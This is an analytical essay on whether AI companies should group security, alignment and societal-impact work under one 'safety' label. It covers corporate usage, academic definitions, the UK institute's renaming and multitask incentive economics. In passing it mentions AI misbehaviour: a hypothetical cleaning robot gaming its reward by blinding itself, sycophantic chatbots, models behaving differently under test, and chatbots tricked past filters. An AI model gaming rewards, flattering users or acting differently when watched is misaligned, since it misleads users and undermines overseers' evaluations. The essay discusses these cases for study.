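# Security, alignment and societal impact under one "safety" label: does bundling them help or hurt?

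## What AI companies put under the word "safety"

AI safety is the usual name for work that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. The companies that build the largest AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people to do this work and publish documents about it. A company may call all of these people safety staff, though their daily work can have little in common. One employee stops hackers from copying a model, another studies why the model flatters its users, and a third estimates how many copywriters will lose work to it.

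In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI defines safety very broadly, as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". The company's public safety page, *Safety at every step*, puts child safety, private information, deepfakes, bias and elections under one heading, next to a link to its thinking on alignment.

Grouping this work under the name "safety" might help a small team that studies bias get funding and attention, because executives already take other work with that name seriously. It might also let a company fund one kind of work and take credit for all of it. To tell which is happening, we first need to distinguish the aims that the name covers.

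### Three aims

Security covers two different problems: protecting models, data and systems from attackers, and preventing deliberate misuse of models. The first includes stopping an intruder from copying a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). An example of misuse is a scammer who opens an ordinary account and has a chatbot write emails posing as a bank. The scammer hasn't broken into anything, and the model has worked as built.

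Researchers disagree about whether malicious misuse is a safety or a security problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey to which over 100 experts contributed, defines security as resilience to technical interference and counts malicious misuse under safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent, so it counts deliberately tricking a chatbot past its filters as a security problem.

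Alignment is work to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary office-cleaning robot that earns a reward when it finds no mess. The robot could earn the reward by cleaning, but also by switching off its own vision or covering the mess with something it can't see through. It would do this because its designers specified the wrong goal, even if nobody hacked it or gave it a malicious order. A common example in chatbots is sycophancy, where a model agrees with its user even when the user is wrong.

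Societal impact covers the effects of AI on people and institutions, such as bias, privacy, jobs, elections and users' wellbeing. A copywriter whose clients switch to a chatbot loses income even if every text the chatbot produces is accurate, harmless and exactly what the client asked for. OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that large productivity gains in copywriting had sometimes contributed to job losses and sometimes to new jobs. It said it did not have a good understanding of the net effect.

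These aims overlap. In Bengio and colleagues' glossary, misalignment can mean a conflict with the intentions of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. Under the last of these definitions, a biased model is misaligned, and alignment includes much of societal impact. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm, defines misalignment much more narrowly, as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent.

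### How the aims differ

| | Is there an adversary? | How soon does harm appear? | How well can a company measure success? | Who gets hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security: attacks on systems | Yes, an intruder or a malicious insider | Soon after a break-in | Fairly well, since testers either get in or fail | The company, then anyone harmed with what the intruder took |
| Security: misuse of models | Yes, the user | Already | Partly, through tests and caught cases | Mostly people outside the company |
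| Alignment | Possibly the AI system itself | Small failures now, the worst ones later if at all | Poorly | Users first, in the extreme case everybody |
| Societal impact | Usually nobody | Bias at once, effects on jobs over years | Worst of all | Whole groups, including people who never use AI |

An adversary changes which defences work. Lin and colleagues explain this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. If the only danger is noise on the line, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes to detect errors. This fails against an eavesdropper who rewrites the message, because the eavesdropper can compute a new checksum for the altered text. Alice then needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a company can be very good at guarding against accidental errors and still be highly vulnerable to attack.

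Shah and colleagues also sort risks by who, if anyone, is the adversary. In misuse it is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI. Two other groups have no adversary: mistakes, where the system doesn't know that it is causing harm, and structural risks, where many people, organisations or AI systems interact and no single one is at fault. Their plan leaves out structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address. That reason is fair, but the exclusion means that a document with both "safety" and "security" in its title omits much of what societal-impact teams work on.

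AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, make the adversary harder to identify. In a talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo argued that misusing an agent will mostly mean telling it to do something harmful by itself. After that instruction, the agent's behavior looks much like that of a misaligned agent acting on no one's orders.

The order of urgency among the three aims depends on which harm is chosen from each. Misuse is the clearest example of a present problem. By March 2022, OpenAI had already stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it hadn't expected, such as spam for dubious medical products. Some alignment failures are also current, while others may come much later. Chatbots already give misleading answers, but Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control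 altogether. On societal impact, their survey found no effect of AI on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

Security, alignment and societal impact probably differ most in how they are measured, and a shared label could do damage there.

 

A company can test its defences against break-ins by hiring a team to attack its own systems. Shah and colleagues point out that even this test can overstate security, since a real attacker may put in far more effort, and they recommend giving the testers extra advantages such as full knowledge of the defences. Alignment has no comparable test. David Krueger, in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, argued that when companies call a model aligned, they mean that it seems aligned to them. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, according to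 Bengio and colleagues, which makes good behaviour under test weaker evidence of alignment. Societal impact is also hard to measure. OpenAI found it difficult to classify single outputs reliably and harder still to measure their social effect at scale, and its internal studies often raised more questions than they answered.

Who is harmed affects who complains, and therefore which problems a company has commercial reasons to fix. Stolen weights harm the company directly, and misaligned behaviour annoys paying customers. OpenAI reported in a post that developers overwhelmingly preferred its InstructGPT models, which it had trained to follow users' intentions, although it had built them for alignment research and not for sales. But the victim of a phishing email or a copywriter who loses clients to AI may never have been a customer. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that what serves the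 user can harm others, and gave the example of fully automated copywriting, which can make information worse for everyone else.

### How one word came to cover all three

The oldest part of what AI companies call "safety" comes from online commerce. In *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, Cryst, Grossman and colleagues trace the phrase "trust and safety" to the auction site eBay, which announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program" in 1999. Three years later, eBay put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a team that looked for fraud before money changed hands. "Trust" meant trust among users and between users and eBay, and "safety" meant keeping users safe. Other internet companies adopted the term, and the field's professional association, TSPA, now describes it in *Introduction to Trust & Safety* as an umbrella term for the teams that protect users from harmful experiences.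 The work grew to include child exploitation, self-harm, terrorism, harassment and disinformation.

AI researchers began using the word separately. According to Lin and colleagues, from the mid-2000s "AI safety" mostly meant keeping hypothetical future systems, far more capable than people, from harming humanity. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues brought the term closer to ordinary engineering by tying it to accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed systems. They strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economics, but treated it as a different class of problem. Their influential paper therefore left security and societal impact out of "AI safety", whereas companies now include both alongside alignment.

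Public products brought these concerns together. A chatbot that anyone can use attracts the same fraud and abuse as an auction site or a social network, and its maker must also consider whether the model does what people intend. In August 2022, OpenAI's post *New and improved content moderation tooling* announced a free tool for developers that checks text for sexual, hateful, violent or self-harm content, which is standard trust-and-safety work. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, it used the tool to warn about or block "unsafe content".

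OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, describes the risks of a new model and the company's tests of it. Its single list of "safety challenges" covers security, alignment and societal impact, including privacy, cybersecurity, biased treatment, economic impacts and "risky emergent behaviors". OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe the model, from fields that included fairness, alignment research, trust and safety, and cybersecurity. OpenAI added in a footnote that the categories overlap and that it did not regard the list as an ideal classification.

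What counts as "safety" has kept changing since. In 2024, Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* reported that people in the industry worried the word would lose its force as it came to include bias and diversity. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. Its section on systemic risks covers jobs and human autonomy.

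### A shared name, a shared unit or a shared measure

A company can bundle security, alignment and societal impact in any of three ways. It can give them one name, put them under one team, manager or budget, or assess them together, such as with one overall score or one decision on whether to release a model.

A company can bundle this work under one name, one manager or one set of tests, and none of these requires the others. One company might share only the name, with a "Safety" page on its website but security staff who report to the head of engineering, alignment researchers who report to the chief scientist and bias specialists who report to the legal department. Another might put all of these people under one vice president and let every group keep its own title and tests.

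On its *Research* page, Anthropic describes all its research teams in one sentence as investigating "the safety, inner workings, and societal impacts of AI models", but it lists Alignment, Societal Impacts, Economic Research and the Frontier Red Team as separate teams, each with its own task. The Frontier Red Team studies what models mean for cybersecurity and biosecurity. The teams may still share a budget or a manager higher up. Anthropic's description also lists societal impacts alongside safety, not as part of it, so the shared label is looser than OpenAI's.

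Combining security, alignment and bias into one score can hide a decline in one of them, which a shared name alone cannot do. Suppose a company scores a model out of 100 on each aim and releases it if the average is at least 70. The first version gets 90 for security, 60 for alignment and 60 for bias, an average of 70. The next version gets 99, 60 and 51, which also averages 70. A committee that looks only at the average will not notice that the model has become more biased. If each aim had a separate minimum of 60, the second version would fail.

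### What counts as help and as hurt

Bundling helps an aim if it leads to more progress on that aim than there would otherwise have been, and hurts it if it leads to less. Three kinds of effect are reasonably easy to observe.

Bundling most visibly affects staffing. An aim may gain people, money or computing power because it is grouped with others under "safety", or lose them to another aim in the group (crowding out). Headcount is only a rough guide to what a team can achieve, since ten people with authority over a release can do more than fifty without it.

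Bundling can also change what a company measures. A joint testing programme might give societal impact its first regular tests. It might equally lead everyone to focus on whatever is easiest to count, and hide changes that improve results on one aim but worsen them on another. OpenAI describes safety as harder to measure, and therefore harder to optimise, than capabilities such as solving maths problems. Similarly, some aims within safety may well be harder to measure and optimise than others.

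Bundling can also affect who is responsible for failures. When a chatbot gives worse advice to one ethnic group than to another, someone should have the job of finding out why and the power to fix it. Having a single head of safety could make that person easier to identify, but bias could become a low priority if that person's career depends on stopping hackers.

Seeing such a change is much easier than showing that bundling caused it. Suppose a company merges its three teams in the same quarter in which it launches a product, replaces an executive and cuts costs, and a year later its societal-impact staff has halved. The merger may have caused the decline, or the cost-cutting may have caused it and the merger only reorganised the remaining staff. Telling these apart would require seeing the same company without the merger, or at least comparing many similar companies of which only some merged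 their teams. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and nobody appears to have isolated the effect of bundling among them.

Information about outcomes is also scarce. Developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, as Bengio and colleagues note, and pre-release test results do not reliably predict risk in real use. So even if a company published every test score, readers would not know whether fewer people came to harm.

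Changes in how companies use the word "safety" also distort data over time. If a company starts calling its content moderators "safety staff", its safety headcount rises without any new hires, then falls again if the company later renames them "operations". Anyone who tracks safety teams, papers or spending over time needs to check whether the work changed or only the label.

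## Arguments for and against one broad label

Most published debate over how broadly to use the word "safety" concerns research fields and public policy. Much of it also applies to companies, but some of the arguments are weaker there.

### The case for the broadest definition

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad label in detail in *What Is AI Safety?*. They compare three definitions of AI safety as a field. The Safety Conception includes a research project if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that looks for hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to reduce the risk.

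A study of whether hiring software discriminates against women counts as AI safety under the Safety Conception but not under the Catastrophic Conception. It counts under the Engineering Conception only if it uses engineering methods. A philosophical argument that highly capable AI systems would tend to seek power counts under the Safety and Catastrophic Conceptions but not under the Engineering Conception. Even the Safety Conception leaves out some work, such as work on who may legitimately hold power over AI or on how AI could improve people's lives, because neither is mainly about reducing harm.

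Many researchers would probably say they accept the Safety Conception, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that these researchers often talk and act as if they held a narrower one. For example, the Wikipedia article on AI safety defines the field as preventing harmful consequences in general, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks, such as human extinction. The philosophers therefore ask which meaning of "AI safety" would be most useful, whatever people mean by it now. They propose that a good definition should explain why the projects everyone already regards as AI safety belong together, and that using it should help to reduce harm.

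They argue that the Catastrophic Conception can't explain why existing projects belong together, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on current models. Methods for training a model on human preferences, or for studying its internal computations, apply to minor harms as much as to catastrophes. Minor and catastrophic harms also often share causes. For example, a language model can write both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained such material. The Engineering Conception can't explain the grouping either, because it leaves out theoretical work on power-seeking, which has long been central to the field.

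Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around a different conception of safety, to test which conception would reduce harm the most. The broad community ranks projects by how much harm they are expected to prevent, and policymakers consult its experts on the same basis. The other two communities put some projects at a disadvantage before comparing their merits. They also worry that a company could exploit the Catastrophic Conception by talking about safety from remote disasters while resisting rules for its current products.

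One objection to a broad label is that the community using it might neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and that the community will still put it first if it prevents more harm than other work.

### From a research field to a company

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also conclude that AI labs should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. This goes well beyond what their argument supports.

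One problem is that they define the broad community as one that chooses the projects that should prevent the most harm, so it could hardly do worse than communities that choose on other grounds. A real company that adopts a broad label has no guarantee of choosing that well. Somebody still has to estimate whether a million dollars would do more good protecting model weights or reducing bias, and there is no common unit for the two. If managers can measure one much better than the other, they may favour it for that reason alone (the multitask problem).

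Work excluded from the "safety" label also has fewer alternatives in a company than in a research field. If AI safety conferences turn away a paper on bias, the researchers can submit it to an AI ethics conference and apply to other funders. A company has one overall budget, and work that no team owns may stop. This is a good reason to make someone responsible for each kind of harm, but one person or team need not be responsible for all of them.

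Medicine is one field with one broad aim, but a hospital can sensibly keep infection control separate from surgery. If infection-control staff reported to the head of surgery, the person who most wanted operations to go ahead would also decide when to stop them.

The argument does support sharing methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest that researchers who study toxic language should follow work on models' internal computations, and that those who study AI deception should draw on studies of misinformation. A company could arrange this through shared tools and regular meetings while keeping each team's budget separate.

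### The case for narrower words

In Semafor's 2024 article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, said that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different problems, so they need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, similarly said that people who are worried about deepfakes should say "deepfakes".

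The article's author, Reed Albergotti, extended this point from words to organisations by asking readers to imagine that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. He thought no agency could manage all of that, and that work on preventing bioweapons would suffer if it were combined with political fights over diversity in AI-generated images. The analogy is good, but the United States has a separate agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work. The analogy therefore supports giving bias its own team and budget, but not removing it from the safety team's list without assigning it to anyone else.

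Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied in the same article that the broad meaning was the original one. She said that academics and trust-and-safety teams had always worked on a wide range of harms, and that some people now wanted to narrow the term. She and Yudkowsky may both be right, since "trust and safety" was already broad when "AI safety" was still narrow.

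People on each side also suspect that the broad label helps the other. Yudkowsky guessed that bias researchers were stretching the word "safety" to kill efforts to prevent extinction. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, urged people who care about present harms to resist the broad label, partly because a well-funded group focused on existential risk increasingly set the terms of debate. He feared that arguments about surveillance and workers' power would be reduced to arguments about audits and reporting requirements. As a precedent, he cited the Truman administration's promise to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence". According to the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, that promise modernised police bureaucracy instead of challenging state violence.

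*AI Safety* (Deepak P., 2024) gives an example of a harm that a safety process could miss. Software rejects a job applicant for reasons that correlate with race or gender. Nobody has hacked it, and it may have passed every ordinary quality check. The applicant may never learn the reason and so can't complain, and the company can keep calling its product safe.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, objects to limiting "safety" to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, because racial discrimination then becomes a lesser problem called "bias". Silva points out that most developers' safety frameworks, their published rules on which risks require safeguards or stop a release, have no trigger for racial harm. NVIDIA's is an exception, as it requires review by an independent ethics committee for "unlawful discrimination at scale".

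Chen and Silva both want more attention to present harms. Which strategy is better for a given company depends on how the company uses the word "safety". If only a safety finding can delay a release, leaving bias outside "safety" means that a bias finding can't delay one. If "safety" is just a heading on a website, adding bias to it achieves little and may give the false impression that someone is dealing with the problem.

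A narrower term may also not keep its narrow meaning. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger recounts how researchers introduced "alignment" for the hard technical problem of building an AI system that people could safely trust to act for them. When GPT-3 arrived, it could do many tasks but didn't reliably follow instructions. Alignment methods turned such models into usable products, and many researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want.

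Krueger argues that the looser uses of "alignment" all make the situation look better than it is. A translation app that translates on request may be "aligned" in that it does what its user intended, but this is little evidence that an autonomous agent shares its user's values well enough to run a business. An AI system that faithfully served a company interested only in profit could also do great harm, yet some researchers treat "solving alignment" as enough to make AI turn out well. Companies that want more precise labels would therefore have to keep checking how their staff use them.

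### Separate definitions, shared management

The distinction between safety and security matters in practice because engineers use different methods for each. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines safety as preventing a system from harming its environment, and security as preventing its environment, often a hostile actor in it, from harming the system. Khlaaf considers alignment a system requirement, a statement of what the system should do, and not a kind of safety.

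Khlaaf illustrates this with a self-driving car. One system requirement is that the car moves into the correct lane for a turn. A safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another driver to brake, accelerate or corner sharply. A car could meet the first requirement and still cause a crash. So a company that equates safety with alignment may check that a model does what the company intended without ever checking whether the intended behaviour hurts somebody else.

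Borrowed terms can mislead in a similar way. In cybersecurity, "red teaming" means staging an attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use it to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, which Khlaaf considers closer to stress testing. Customers who read that a model has been red-teamed may wrongly conclude that the company has tested its own defences against attackers.

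But even more careful definitions can put the same case in different categories. Suppose a scammer tricks a chatbot into writing a phishing email. This is a security problem under the test of intent that Lin and colleagues use, but the harm to the recipient is a safety problem under Khlaaf's definition. A company that split its staff along either line would still need to decide who handles misuse.

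In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) classify breaking a chatbot's guardrail as a security failure and the harm that follows as a safety failure. They conclude that organisations should manage safety and security together but name both explicitly.

Their main reason is that attackers can make rare failures frequent. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in a million ordinary requests. A safety team that looks at averages may reasonably accept that rate, but an attacker who learns which request triggers the answer can get it every time. A team that only thinks about attackers may make the opposite mistake and reject a simple filter because a determined attacker could get past it, even though the filter would prevent many accidents.

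Qi and colleagues offer some evidence that putting security under the "safety" label can hide it. In Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models, they found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and none of the five referred to the security of AI. A word count is weak evidence, since a report can discuss attacks without using the word "security". Medical devices are a better example, because a general duty of safety was evidently not enough to ensure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity. They already had to follow a risk-management framework for safety, but in 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration issued separate guidance to make sure that they considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress made this a legal requirement.

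Nuclear diplomacy gives a reason to keep some of the work separate. According to Qi and colleagues, the United States often found it easier to share nuclear safety technology with other countries than nuclear security technology, which could reveal weaknesses in its own defences. Chinese and Russian each use one word for both, so negotiators had to spell out which they meant. AI companies face a similar problem. Alignment researchers may benefit from publishing a flaw so others can study it, while security staff may need to keep it secret until they fix it. A single publication policy for both groups would probably serve one of them badly.

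Lin and colleagues also recommend unified risk management, although they insist on separate definitions. So one can argue for distinct terms and still support a joint decision on whether to release a model, provided that each aim has its own tests and someone with the expertise to interpret them.

### Coalitions between present and future concerns

Researchers on present harms and researchers on future catastrophes also have reasons to cooperate. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, but argues that the two often work on the same problem under different names. Ethics researchers want companies to explain automated decisions to the people affected, and safety researchers want to understand a model's internal computations, so both need to know why a model did what it did.

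Present harms could also make catastrophes more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI can increase other existential risks, even without a misaligned superintelligence. For instance, a government might handle a severe pandemic worse if AI-generated falsehoods had made people distrust health officials. Someone who cares only about extinction would then have a reason to fund work on misinformation.

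Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish bridging problems from bridging communities or worldviews, and argue only for the first. They think that forcing the communities together could dilute useful differences between them. They also describe "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share a venue but talk past each other. This can help them form a broad coalition, but it also lets organisations invoke each other's concerns as cover without changing their own priorities. A company that puts bias and alignment on the same safety page but does no joint work on them fits this description well.

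Researchers who cooperate may still favour work that engineers can easily use. Roytburg and Miller describe a common complaint that "justice" and "inclusivity" are too vague as demands to implement in a model's training. An instruction to halve the rate of successful attacks is much easier to act on, so a joint team might gradually focus more on security even if all its members cared about bias.

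### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Many critics of existential-risk research say it draws attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, putting both concerns under one label could hurt work on societal impact, because the more dramatic concern would get more of the attention.

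The claim that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms has several steps that could fail. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes one version, in which the talk distracts by increasing hype and investment in AI. But ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did attract investment, people would not necessarily work less on present harms.

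Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the distraction occurs among the public. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

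The headlines about existential risk made people somewhat more worried about it. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such risk by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people rated throughout as more likely than existential harms.

One result pointed the other way. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third study was larger and found no such effect.

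Sources disagree about how much follows from this. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post, treats the study as showing that the distraction claim is untrue. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes made the weaker claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

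The weaker claim is right because public concern and company budgets work differently. A survey participant can rate extinction as more serious without rating bias as less serious. If a company with 50 safety staff moves five of them from bias to catastrophic risk, it has five fewer people on bias unless it hires replacements. But executives who fear catastrophe might double the whole safety budget, which could also increase funding for work on bias. Showing people headlines for a few minutes can't establish which of these happens inside a company over several years.

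### Two renamed institutes

In February 2025, the UK government changed the name of its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models, to the AI Security Institute. The change is a useful test of whether a narrower word affects which aims an organisation pursues, though a public body may not behave like a company.

Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute's founding aims included tackling the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons and the possible loss of human control over superintelligent AI. Its founding policy paper also mentioned societal concerns. Deepak P. quotes the paper's warning that AI could "concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few", but saw hardly any practical plan for such problems in any AI safety initiative of the time. Nelson also described the British approach as narrow and technical a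 year before the institute was renamed.

The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Alignment stayed in the remit, at least on paper, since a ministerial statement republished by the parliamentary records site Parallel Parliament (2025) still mentions risks "from the models themselves". But the government said the institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech", as The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported.

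So the narrower word, "security", still covered some harms to ordinary people, including fraud and child sexual abuse. The word suits harms that have an adversary, and both of these involve an offender, whereas bias usually doesn't.

The government gave conflicting accounts of whether the work itself had changed. The press release from DSIT (2025), the responsible department, called the renaming a "reset", but Kyle said the work "won't change". In a statement on the UK Parliament website, he said that the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that his department dealt with the other issues. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, objected to the institute's partnership with the Ministry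 of Defence's science laboratory in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, and warned that the most advanced models could themselves threaten national security.

If Kyle was right, the renaming did little to reduce work on bias, because the institute had done little of it. Comparing the institute's projects and staff before and after the renaming would test this better than comparing official statements. The new name did at least make the omission visible. Under the old name, the institute could have stopped working on bias without telling anyone, and critics would have had less to object to.

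In June 2025, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Semafor had reported a year earlier that the institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. The British institute had a much narrower remit, yet it had already dropped "safety" from its name. A narrow remit may therefore do little to help an institute keep the word once people associate it with bias and free speech.

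## What economic theory predicts, and how it fares in the field

Economists have long studied what happens when one worker or team has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Their models are about teachers, builders and sales staff, but they give fairly precise conditions under which adding a task to a job harms work on the others. Researchers have tested some of these predictions in factories and with company data.

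### The multitask model

The standard model comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as creative thinking and good writing. Earlier models of incentive pay couldn't capture this concern because each worker in them had only one task.

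In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks. Effort benefits the employer but takes the worker's time or energy. The employer sees only noisy measures of the results, and some tasks may have no measure at all. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The worker dislikes risk, so when a bonus is based on a very noisy measure, the employer has to pay extra to compensate for an income that depends partly on luck.

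Much then depends on how the tasks interact. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. Limited working hours make most tasks substitutes to some degree, but work on one task can produce skills or tools that help with another.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonuses includes how work on one task changes the worker's cost of effort on another, but not how it changes the other task's value to the employer. A common argument for a single safety team is that a model is only safe if it is secure, aligned and fair all at once. That may well be true, but it concerns the value of the work. Security, alignment and fairness can all be essential to the product and still compete for the same engineer's time.

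### A worked example with two tasks

Suppose one team works on both security and bias, with efforts e1 and e2. Its cost is

½(e1² + e2²) + g·e1·e2

The number g describes how the tasks interact. If g is positive they are substitutes, and if it is negative they are complements. The company rewards the team with b1·e1 + b2·e2, where the rewards b1 and b2 can include promotions and praise as well as money. The team adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it earns, so b1 = e1 + g·e2 and b2 = e2 + g·e1. Solving these two equations gives

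e1 = (b1 − g·b2)/(1 − g²) and e2 = (b2 − g·b1)/(1 − g²)

If g = 0.5, the tasks are substitutes, and with both rewards set at 1 the team puts 0.67 into each task. After a break-in, the company raises the reward for security to 1.5. Effort on security rises to 1.33 and crowds out work on bias, which falls to 0.33 even though its reward is unchanged and nobody decided to cut it. At a security reward of 2, the team would stop working on bias.

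With g = −0.5 the tasks are complements, perhaps because both use the same testing software. The team puts 2 units of effort into each task when both rewards are 1. When the reward for security rises to 1.5, effort on security rises to 2.67 and effort on bias also rises, to 2.33.

If the company instead gives the two tasks to separate teams, neither team's work makes the other's harder or easier. Each team puts in effort equal to its own reward.

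| Efforts on security and bias | Both rewards at 1 | Security reward raised to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One team, tasks are substitutes | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1.33 and 0.33 |
| One team, tasks are complements | 2 and 2 | 2.67 and 2.33 |
| Two separate teams | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 1 |

Bundling hurts when tasks are substitutes, because a joint team does less of both than separate teams would, and helps when they are complements, because it does more of both. This holds even when the rewards are equal. It therefore matters a great deal whether security, alignment and societal impact help or hinder one another, both inside a model and in the staff's daily work.

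The comparison favors separate teams because it gives the company two full teams instead of one. Suppose instead that the company splits its existing staff in half, and that each extra unit of effort is twice as costly for a half-sized team. Each half then supplies 0.5 units of effort when both rewards are 1. After the break-in, the security half supplies 0.75 and the bias half still supplies 0.5. The joint team with substitute tasks did more of both at first (0.67 each), and more in total after the break-in. Splitting the staff increases work on bias only once the reward for security exceeds 1.25. For a company that can't hire, separation therefore protects the less rewarded task when the rewards differ enough, but it reduces the total amount of work.

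Separate teams still compete for money, because the executive who divides the safety budget also has several tasks, and a dollar spent on security can't go to bias. If the board asks about break-ins every month and about bias once a year, money will probably move from the bias team to the security team, much as effort moved within the joint team. Separate teams still have the advantage that a budget cut leaves a record, whereas a joint team may gradually stop working on bias with nothing on paper to show it.

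### How strongly to reward what a company can measure

Suppose now that the company can measure work on security but not on bias. The staff do some work on bias anyway because they care about it. One might expect the company to reward security work in proportion to its value and hope that the staff keep working on bias without a reward.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that this is a mistake if the tasks are substitutes. In the example above, and leaving risk aside, their formula gives the best bonus for security as

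B1 − g·B2

where B1 and B2 are what a little more effort on security and on bias is worth to the company. If both are worth 1 and g = 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. The company should pay for security work at half its value, even if it can measure that work perfectly. If work on bias is worth twice as much as work on security, the best bonus is zero. With complements (g = −0.5) and equal values the best bonus is 1.5, which is more than security is worth by itself, because effort on security makes work on bias easier.

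When the measure is noisy and the staff dislike risk, the bonus should be smaller still:

(B1 − g·B2)/(1 + r·σ²·(1 − g²))

Here r is the staff's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the noise.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, though delays are common and completion dates are easy to check. A builder racing for a bonus would skimp on attention to detail and helpful advice, which are hard to write into a contract. Commercial construction contracts often do reward finishing on time, and the two economists think this is because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality better.

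Fast-food chains fit the theory too. A franchisee who owns a restaurant pays the chain a royalty of at most 10% of sales and keeps the rest, whereas managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, owners already have a reason to protect the business's long-term value, but a hired manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. This evidence is suggestive at best, since owners and managers may differ in other ways.

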